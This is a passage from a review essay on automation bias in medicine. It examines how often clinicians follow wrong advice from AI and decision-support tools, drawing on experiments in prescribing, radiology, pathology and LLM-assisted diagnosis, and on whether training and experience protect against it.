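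Suppose each case has only two possible answers and the clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. In 100 cases, they will disagree 26 times, and the tool will be right in 18 of these and the clinician in eight. If she has no other evidence about which of them is right, she should follow the tool, because it is right in about 69% of their disagreements. She will then make eight errors that she would not have made alone and avoid 18 that she would have made. None of the eight is automation bias, because she gave the tool's advice the weight it deserved.

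Whether the junior doctor showed automation bias depends on whether something about this patient should have made her doubt the tool. Jovchevski and colleagues count a case as automation bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence that someone trained for her role could have recognised with proper effort. An allergy recorded in the chart meets this condition, but a subtle pattern that only a specialist would notice does not. If the chart held no warning, the doctor made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If the allergy was on the first page and she did not read it, she was biased. The tool is generally better than she is, but its average record is a poor guide to a case in which it has visibly missed a fact.

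Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when the person fails to look at such evidence, and strong when she looks at it and follows the tool anyway. They consider the objection that strong bias may just be rational deference by someone unsure of her own judgement. They first reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the tool's abilities warrant, however confident the user is in her own judgement. But they assess whether trust is excessive by whether the decisions turned out right, and by that test all eight of the junior doctor's errors could count as bias.

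The other reply is more convincing. In its example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but an AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few people with irregular incomes, yet he follows it because it has usually been right. His low confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case and did not act on it.

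They also exclude evidence that a person could not reasonably be expected to reach, for example because of her workload. By this standard, a doctor with 30 patients and no time to open the chart would not be biased. This is fair to the doctor, but the patient still gets the wrong drug. A hospital measuring the harm a tool causes should therefore count the error, whether or not the doctor is to blame.

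### Why people follow wrong advice

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that people check less when a machine seems to be checking for them. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who made commission errors had looked at less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. But people might also look at the contrary evidence and give it too little weight. Skitka designed three further studies to distinguish between these explanations.

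In one study by Skitka, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students saw both readings and were told how reliable each source was, with the reliability figures varying across 18 choices. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable. Similar studies about a car and a nuclear plant also found no general preference for the computer, although students tended to favour whichever source called for action. Skitka concluded that people had made commission errors in the flight task because they failed to look at the gauges.

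The conclusion may be too strong. A student who reads that the gauges are right 80% of the time has an easier job than a clinician, who must judge for herself how far to trust a laboratory result or her own examination. Lyell and colleagues also mention experiments in which some people looked at all the necessary information and still followed wrong advice, an effect called "looking but not seeing". We cannot tell from a record of where people looked whether they failed to take in the evidence or took it in and discounted it.

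Better evidence for discounting comes from a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Players judged from a partner's past choices whether the partner would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from an expert had no significant effect. These players had already assessed the evidence, so failing to look at it cannot explain why they cooperated. However, the game is very different from medical practice, and it shows only that discounting can happen.

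People may also feel that the machine has taken over part of their responsibility. In Skitka's flight task, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). But the analysis included only 39 students, who answered the questions after the task, so some may have been describing what they had done. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the second person did not reduce either kind of error. This might be because people try less hard when they share a task, or because the second person was busy with the 75 multiplication problems Skitka had given each co-pilot. Skitka and Mosier tested the effect of responsibility more directly in a separate experiment, which varied whether people had to answer for their decisions.

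The remaining explanation is the effort of verification. Confirming an allergy takes a few seconds, but a doctor checking a diagnosis may have to repeat most of the work that the tool was meant to save. Lyell and Coiera's review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found automation bias even among people with only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, so competition between tasks cannot be the whole cause.

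Lyell and colleagues tested this explanation in the prescribing experiment by giving students simple cases with six pieces of information and complex ones with 17. Students followed wrong advice about equally often in both, which does not support the explanation. This is only weak evidence against it, because the complex cases may not have been much harder to check. Students without alerts missed the dangerous medicine in 46% of the simple cases and 48% of the complex ones.

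Of the four explanations, less checking has the best support, particularly for omission errors. The others may well contribute, and if verification takes a lot of time or effort, that would itself be a reason to check less.

### Two measures and the need for an unaided condition

Researchers can ask clinicians for a judgement before and after they see the advice, and count how often wrong advice reverses a correct first judgement. They can also compare clinicians' accuracy on the same cases with wrong advice and with no advice.

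Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. Clinicians working alone are right in 80% of those 90 cases and 80% of the other ten. With the tool, they are right in 95% of the 90 and 50% of the ten. The table gives the number of correct decisions for clinicians working alone, for clinicians using the tool, and for a clinician who accepts every recommendation.

| | Tool right (90 cases) | Tool wrong (10 cases) | All 100 cases |
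|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Clinicians with the tool | 85.5 | 5 | 90.5 |
| Accepting all advice | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Total accuracy rises from 80% to 90.5%, while accuracy on the wrong-advice cases falls from 80% to 50%. The tool helps on balance, since clinicians gain 13.5 correct decisions and lose three. A hospital that withdrew it would regain the three but lose the 13.5, which would be worse overall unless the three errors are much more harmful than the others. But total accuracy is almost useless for judging whether clinicians are using their own judgement, because someone who accepted all the advice would score only half a point less.

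Skitka's flight task produced the same pattern. The aid raised total accuracy by five points, but accuracy on the six unannounced events was 97% without it and about 59% with it. (Skitka's discussion gives 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59%.)

Reversal rates depend heavily on which cases researchers include in the denominator. In the table, clinicians would have been right in eight of the ten wrong-advice cases on their own, but they are right in five with the tool. If the difference is three reversals, the rate is 3% of all cases but 37.5% of the cases in which a reversal was possible. Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 reversals in 560 AI-assisted judgements and reported a rate of about 7%. Those 560 include judgements where the AI was right or the pathologist's first estimate was wrong, so the rate among judgements where a reversal was possible must be higher.

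However, some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who assesses the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give one estimate above 25% and one below, even without advice. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task unaided, so they could not subtract these changes.

A study that gives everyone the tool for every judgement cannot show automation bias, because it does not measure how clinicians perform without the tool. Such a study might find that clinicians are right in 95% of cases when the tool is right and in 50% when it is wrong. Bad advice could explain the gap, but so could the cases themselves. Tools often fail on difficult cases, such as blurred images or unusual patients, and clinicians might have been right in only half of those without the tool. If clinicians working alone were right in 80% of the cases the tool got wrong, that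 would show that the advice had reduced their accuracy. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies had reported a statistical test of automation bias against a control condition.

Commission errors seem hard to compare this way, because people can't follow a wrong instruction they never received. Skitka therefore made no comparison. Lyell and colleagues made one by counting how often students left out the same safe medicine when there was no alert, which gave the figure of 7%.

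Neither measure alone can show that people gave the advice more weight than it deserved. The junior doctor who sensibly follows a better tool would still record eight reversals in 100 cases. Experimenters can rule out justified trust by giving participants a source that the participants know is more reliable than the tool. Skitka used the map and gauges, and Lyell and colleagues used a drug reference that they told students to believe over the alerts. Rosbach's pathologists had only the image and their own judgement to check the AI against, so some of their reversals may have been reasonable.

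## How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers have reported that clinicians follow wrong advice in 6% to well over half of cases. The figures vary so much partly because researchers count different things, and many studies had no unaided condition for comparison. Almost all the figures come from invented patients or stored images.

### The evidence before 2025

For the systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) retrieved 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. Most of the research showed that people performed better overall with decision support, but researchers often overlooked the new errors it could introduce. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a typical early figure from a study of a computerised diagnostic system, in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases.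 The 6% seems to be a share of all cases, not just those in which the system was wrong.

One of the few figures from real patient care comes from a 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, according to *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots. However, some of the clinicians might have misread the same tracings without the computer.

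*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021) reports a randomised trial from Japan in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without an AI's list of possible diagnoses. The list contained the right answer in half of the cases. Doctors with the list were right in 84% of the cases where it contained the answer and 31% of the cases where it didn't. Doctors without the list were right in 73% and 39% of the same cases, so most of the fall in accuracy came from the difficulty of the cases. When the list lacked the right answer, doctors who saw it were eight points less accurate than doctors who didn't. The list might have caused that difference, but it was not statistically significant.

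The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is stronger evidence of harm, because faulty software raised omission errors by 29 percentage points and commission errors by 57 points compared with no alerts. The students made these errors even though they had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

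With correct alerts, the same students missed the dangerous medicine in only 8% of cases, compared with 49% without alerts. Across both kinds of error, correct software prevented about 43 errors per 100 cases and faulty software added about 86. The software would have to fail in about a third of cases before the students were better off without it. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that students would behave the same way however often the software failed.

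*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps include the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate the harm.

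### Doctors who could see that the AI was wrong

In all these experiments, clinicians judged each case without learning what happened to the patient. Doctors might do better if they could see a tool's mistakes in their patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 doctors.

Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug of unproven effectiveness. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. Right after each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug had the same effect in both groups.

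In the experiment with 105 doctors, the drug raised patients' chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. The doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the "less sensitive" ones. The average doctor therefore left about ten more patients untreated in the second group than in the first, so about five fewer patients recovered.

Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the less sensitive. The doctors had made the labels look accurate by giving the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients in that group recover, compared with 14 of the others. A doctor who compared those totals would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare only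 the patients she had treated, about 70% of whom recovered in each group.

That explanation does not work for the experiment with 118 doctors, in which the drug was useless. Every patient had a 70% chance of recovery with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero. They had good evidence that the drug did not work, since the average doctor left 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and about 13 of them recovered.

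Only part of this mistake is due to the AI. Even without automated advice, people often credit a useless treatment when both treatment and recovery are common. The best measure of the AI's influence is the difference of about 20 points between the two ratings. No group of doctors saw the patients without labels, so the labels may have led doctors to treat one group of patients too much, the other too little, or both.

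The main objection is that following the AI was sensible, because the doctors knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was well tested or experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference. The objection is persuasive for the first few patients but much less so for the final ratings, when the doctors had seen 60 outcomes and only had to judge what they had seen. Doctors who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more, so asking staff how much they trust a tool may be a poor way to find those who rely on it too much.

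In practice, doctors know far more about the disease and the patient, which should help them spot a bad classification. But they rarely see 60 similar patients in a row or learn each outcome immediately, so a hospital should not count on them to notice a faulty model through ordinary experience.

### A model's prediction against a clinical trial

Doctors on a ward also have other evidence to weigh against a tool's advice. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave 32 physicians trial results and model predictions that sometimes disagreed. The physicians considered 12 versions of the case of a 62-year-old man with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In each version they chose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment after reading the results of a simulated randomised trial, which always favoured red. They chose again after seeing a simulated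 model's prediction for this patient, and a third time after reading how the model had been trained and validated.

Many physicians changed their minds as soon as they saw the model's prediction, before they had read anything about the model's quality. In one version, the patient met the trial's entry criteria, but the model predicted that the red treatment would not extend the time he lived without his cancer progressing. Twenty-one of the 32 physicians (66%) switched to the blue treatment. When the model also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 (88%) switched.

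These are not error rates, because the patients were invented and neither treatment was the right answer. The model in these two versions had learned from similar patients, and a good prediction for one person may deserve more weight than a trial's average result. The display may also have encouraged switching by labelling the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level".

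Another version is better evidence of over-reliance. This patient was too ill to qualify for the trial and had chronic kidney disease. The model predicted no benefit from red, and 23 physicians (72%) switched to blue. They then learned that the model's training data included no patients like this one. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice. One physician said in an interview that the information was "a disclaimer and not a big deal" because the model had performed well in general, and that the honesty of the disclosure increased confidence in the model.

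The disclosure had more effect in a similar version where the model's predictions were mixed, and nine physicians changed their choice after reading it. Such information can therefore matter at the bedside, but it often changed the physicians' confidence without changing their choice. Twenty of the 32 could not correctly describe a validation procedure whose results they had just used to rate the model. These findings support the earlier argument that source attributes are more useful to a committee than to a clinician at the bedside, although Hussain and colleagues did not test committees.

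The sample was small and unusual. Only 11% of the physicians invited took part. All 32 participants were 40 or younger, and 29 were still in training. They also had to pick red or blue, although many would have preferred to ask a colleague or order another test.

### Changing an answer after seeing advice

Doctors who readily change their answers benefit from good advice but are also exposed to bad advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing symptoms that suggested heart disease. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after receiving advice from GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The average score rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who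 saw a Black female patient.

The scores could rise only because most of the useful advice was right, so the experiment shows that physicians will revise their answers but not how often they would follow wrong advice. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. After an AI alert, emergency doctors in that study ordered scans for about two-thirds of the subtle collapsed lungs they had first missed. But every alert was correct, so the study does not measure automation bias.

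Goh and colleagues also describe a harm that a count of reversals would miss. At first, only 12% of the physicians answered the question about urgency correctly, by choosing to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers repeated the question with a later version of the chatbot, it sometimes recommended the stress test too. Most of the physicians would have seen that advice as confirmation of their wrong answer. They would have had no correct answer to reverse, but the advice might still have stopped them from looking further.

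Doctors also differ greatly in how often they change their decisions. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025), 17 evaluators planned radiation doses with and without AI advice. They adjusted 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer. Among those planning lung cancer treatment, some changed nothing and others changed every decision, so an average rate may not show that a few people accept almost all the advice.

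*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on how clinicians respond to wrong advice. It combines six sets of experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images. Each person recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's opinion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 80% of the time in at least five of the six settings.

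When the AI disagreed with them, the professionals adopted its answer 28% of the time. A rough estimate from the published odds ratios is that they gave up a correct first answer in 15% to 20% of the cases where the AI was wrong. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they kept the wrong answer more than 60% of the time. Ignoring good advice was therefore the bigger problem in these experiments, and a hospital that simply taught its staff to distrust the tool could make their diagnoses worse.

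### Mistakes that doctors and software share

When a tool gives advice throughout a consultation, researchers cannot easily compare a doctor's answers before and after the advice, because it begins before she has settled on a diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) addressed this problem by showing doctors the advice in only some consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses, even when the doctor could not see them.

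When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if it was hidden. The same symptoms had evidently misled both the doctors and the software. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a researcher might have reported that doctors followed wrong advice more than half the time. Seeing the suggestion could account for only about 17 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

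The doctors also did better overall with the assistant, including the right diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. However, Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and did not let doctors consult any other source, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

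### Why the rates differ

The table lists the main results with what each one measures and when the advice appeared.

| Experiment | When the advice appeared | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | After the student entered a prescription | Extra safe medicines left out because of a false alert | 57 percentage points |
| Vinas and colleagues | Before the decision | Difference in treatment between two meaningless labels | 34 and 41 percentage points |
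| Hussain and colleagues | After a first choice | Physicians who switched when the model predicted no benefit from the trial's preferred treatment | 66%, 88% and 72% in the three versions described above |
| Cabitza and colleagues | After a first diagnosis | Correct first answers given up for wrong advice | Roughly 15% to 20% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | During the consultation | Extra agreement with a wrong diagnosis when it was visible | 17 percentage points, not significant |

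Averaging these figures would be misleading because a switch between two treatments is not the same as an error. The pathology experiment's rate of about 7% also differs, because it is a share of all cases. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study in which deliberately biased AI lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. This change in accuracy cannot be compared directly with a reversal rate either.

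Results would probably still differ if every study used the same measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Task difficulty matters because people have less reason to resist advice when they know little about the problem. The doctors treating an invented disease, for example, had no relevant medical knowledge to check the AI's labels against. In the experiments that Cabitza and colleagues combined, radiologists reading knee scans deferred to the AI in 13% of disagreements, compared with 44% for orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays. Difficulty might explain part of this gap, but the X-ray figure comes from only seven readers and 12 images.

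*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which primary care doctors' accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong answers with convincing explanations. Members of the public did much worse with the same kind of advice.

A plausible mistake is harder to reject than an absurd one, and researchers decide how plausible their planted errors are. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) used ChatGPT to draft short cases and deliberately wrong recommendations, and a physician confirmed which recommendations were wrong. Errors that one physician can readily identify from a short text may be easier to catch than a real model's errors. The wrong diagnoses in the Spanish consultations were more plausible, as the doctors' agreement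 with the hidden suggestions shows.

Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely more on highly accurate automation. Clinicians could therefore follow a larger share of a more accurate tool's errors, yet the tool could still cause less harm because it makes fewer of them. Suppose one tool is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and clinicians follow 20% of its errors, while another is wrong in 5 of 100 and they follow 60%. Clinicians would follow six errors from the first tool and three from the second. A hospital needs to know both how often a tool is wrong and how often clinicians follow its wrong advice.

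Clinicians probably resist wrong advice better if they commit to an answer before seeing it. The relatively low rate that Cabitza and colleagues found is consistent with this. But the myeloma physicians also chose first, and most of them switched, so timing cannot explain everything. None of the experiments in the table compared clinicians who saw the advice first with clinicians who answered first on the same cases, which would isolate the effect of timing.

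### From vignettes to wards

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients, and planted errors in the advice. This design is good for establishing causes because the researcher knows the right answer and can show the same case with and without bad advice, which would be unethical with real patients. The prescribing experiment therefore gives good evidence that faulty alerts cause errors. But a hospital can't use the results to estimate how many such errors its own staff make, and Lyell and colleagues explicitly warn against doing so.

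Experiments usually plant errors much more often than a good tool would make them. In half of the cases where the students had software, it was faulty, and the radiologists received wrong suggestions for 12 of their last 40 mammograms. A doctor whose tool fails for one patient in 100 may be less prepared for an error. Sepsis alerts present the opposite problem, because about six of every seven are false at the accuracy described earlier for Epic's second model. Staff who receive them are used to rejecting advice, so an experiment with a mostly reliable tool is a poor guide to their behaviour.

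Vignettes also remove many of the ways a clinician might discover an error. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* criticises studies that compare language models with doctors only on written cases, where doctors cannot use much of their skill. The criticism also applies to studies of wrong advice. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient, repeat a suspicious blood test or wait an hour to see what changes. She also knows that a real person will suffer if she is wrong. These differences should make her less likely to follow bad advice than someone answering an online survey.

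Other conditions on a ward may make a clinician more likely to follow wrong advice. She has many patients and frequent interruptions, and may have only a minute to check. Interruptions had no effect on automation bias in the prescribing experiment, but the students could see their half-finished orders on the screen when they returned to the task. Clinicians on a ward can also choose whether to consult a chatbot, as the doctors could in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Those who consult it may be the least sure of the answer.

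To make the setting more realistic, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put physicians in a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, an AI display and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Unlike with a written case, they could examine the "patient" before deciding. But when the researchers tried the cases on other doctors beforehand, the doctors agreed with them 93% of the time about which recommendations were unsafe. Most intensive care doctors would probably recognise errors that clear, so the simulation tests obvious mistakes better than subtle ones.

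Even a perfect measure of individual behaviour would not show how many errors reach patients, because colleagues check each other's work. If a doctor follows 40% of a tool's wrong drug recommendations and a pharmacist catches half of the resulting errors, 20% of the wrong recommendations reach the patient. The pharmacist will catch fewer if she sees the same recommendation and trusts it too, or if she assumes the doctor has already checked it. In Skitka's flight experiment, pairs of people made as many errors as people working alone, so adding a second person may not reduce errors.

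The harm from wrong advice also depends on what the clinician does in response. A nurse who believes a false sepsis alert may only ask a doctor to look at the patient, which takes a few minutes, but a doctor who believes it may give antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. Most of the experiments described here tested doctors or medical students, although many hospital alerts go to nurses first. *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, describes an exception, in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged which patients would need urgent care. They performed much better with accurate predictions and much worse with inaccurate ones.

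Hospitals could measure automation bias in real care by adapting the method of hidden suggestions. Many already run a new model in silent mode before launch, recording its predictions without showing them to clinicians. For cases where the model was wrong, they could compare how often clinicians made the same mistake before and after the predictions became visible. The increase would be an estimate of the errors the tool had caused. Changes in staff and patients over time would make the estimate imperfect, but a hospital could improve it by launching the tool on some wards before others and comparing them over the same months.

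## Whether training and experience protect clinicians

A hospital that limits a tool to senior or specially trained staff assumes that these staff will follow its wrong advice less often than their colleagues would. This is plausible, since senior staff know more about the patient's condition and trained staff know more about the tool. Experiments offer some support for this among experienced specialists reading images, but they have hardly tested whether training has the same effect.

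### A trial of physicians trained to use chatbots

The most relevant trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025, and Qazi and colleagues have since published it in a journal. The 44 registered physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* counted as "AI-trained" because they had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, about half a working week. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's answers critically. FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* reproduces the trial's registration, which set a lower minimum of 10 hours, including hands-on practice.

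Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary reference sources and optional diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

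Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with partly wrong advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice, an adjusted gap of about 18 points. Participants did not have to consult the chatbot, but about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

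These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses was about 37 points in the cases with wrong advice. The gap was probably larger among the physicians who read that advice, since it could not have misled the others.

However, every group in the trial had a chatbot, so the gap includes both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice. It therefore overstates automation bias by an unknown amount.

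*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial also had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly, or much worse. Two related trials cannot show which, because they also enrolled only trained physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 60 physicians, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 72.

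A hospital can conclude that physicians remain seriously vulnerable to wrong advice after a 20-hour course, but not that the course was useless. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train a random half of a group of physicians and then show wrong advice to all of them. Until someone does this, hospitals in the European Union will not know how many errors they prevent by training their overseers, as the AI Act requires.

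### Early experiments on expertise

The research on experience is older and larger. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

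About 42% of the non-radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, compared with 28% of the radiologists. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' own summary, concluded that over-reliance was greater among doctors with less expertise.

That conclusion is open to doubt, because radiologists are better at reading X-rays anyway and nobody read them without advice. Radiologists performed 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors performed 38% better. Expertise may therefore have made doctors more accurate in general without making them less sensitive to the quality of the advice.

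The radiologists also rated advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses. Among doctors of the same specialty, none of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who was susceptible to wrong advice. More experienced radiologists made more accurate diagnoses overall, but a hospital that selected them would have no good reason to expect them to resist wrong advice better.

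Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found a clearer difference in the mammogram experiment described earlier. Even very experienced radiologists correctly rated only 46% of the 12 mammograms that the supposed AI got wrong, compared with 25% for moderately experienced radiologists and 20% for inexperienced ones. A hospital that required only moderate experience would therefore have gained very little.

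The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. But this experiment had no readings without advice either, so the very experienced radiologists may have trusted the AI less or may have been better at reading those 12 mammograms.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase on a 100-point scale, when unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

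Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI, and a model that combined all three did no better. The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced radiologists' errors slightly, but when it was more than 80 points out, it increased them by about 17 points.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether weaker radiologists gained more from the AI. They found no significant link when they measured unaided skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. Weaker radiologists did appear to gain more when both were measured on the same cases, but a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will usually do better on them the next time, with or without AI.

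### Newer results from brain scans and pathology

A small German experiment gives the best support for relying on experience. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 20 brain scans. Each read every scan once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had wrongly flagged a normal artery in half of the scans.

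Without the software, radiologists at all three levels of experience were certain that these arteries were normal in 60% to 63% of readings. With it, the figure fell to 23% for the inexperienced and 47% for the moderately experienced, but stayed at 63% for the very experienced. Because the groups performed about equally without the software, greater skill at detecting aneurysms cannot explain the difference. Experience seems to have protected the very experienced radiologists from the software's false flags, although there were only three of them.

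The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. Together, these three doctors found about 11 more aneurysms with the software and recommended 12 more follow-up MRI scans for arteries that were normal. Since a missed aneurysm can kill a patient, the extra scans might well be justified. The very experienced radiologists found 94% alone and 97% with the software. A hospital that gave the software only to them would have avoided most of the extra scans but lost most of the benefit.

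Experience may protect less well against omission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. Many of the radiologists Kim and colleagues tested likewise trusted the software to be highly sensitive and worried little about what it might miss.

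In a 2026 pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues measured how much experience reduces reliance in general. They divided their 28 participants into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15. On the 0-to-1 weight-of-advice scale, which measures how far participants moved towards the AI's estimate, reliance averaged about 0.5. Each step up in experience lowered it by 0.06, so it would be about 0.18 lower in the top band than in the bottom band. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

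The effect of experience is moderate, and it is uncertain for the least experienced pathologists because only two participants had under five years of experience, while 15 had more than 15. When the pathologists had only ten seconds for each image, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, about as much as one step in experience lowered it. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates whether or not time was limited, but under time pressure the estimates in those cases were further from the truth. A hospital that reserves a tool for senior staff but gives them too many cases could lose some of the protection it expected from their experience.

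Relying less on the AI also does not necessarily mean judging its advice better. The participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI 67 times, giving up a correct answer in 38 cases and correcting a wrong one in 29. More experienced pathologists would have avoided some of the 38 errors by relying on the AI less, but they might also have missed some of the 29 corrections. Rosbach and colleagues related experience to reliance on all advice, so their result cannot show that senior pathologists were better at telling right advice from wrong.

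### Why experience seems to help in some studies but not others

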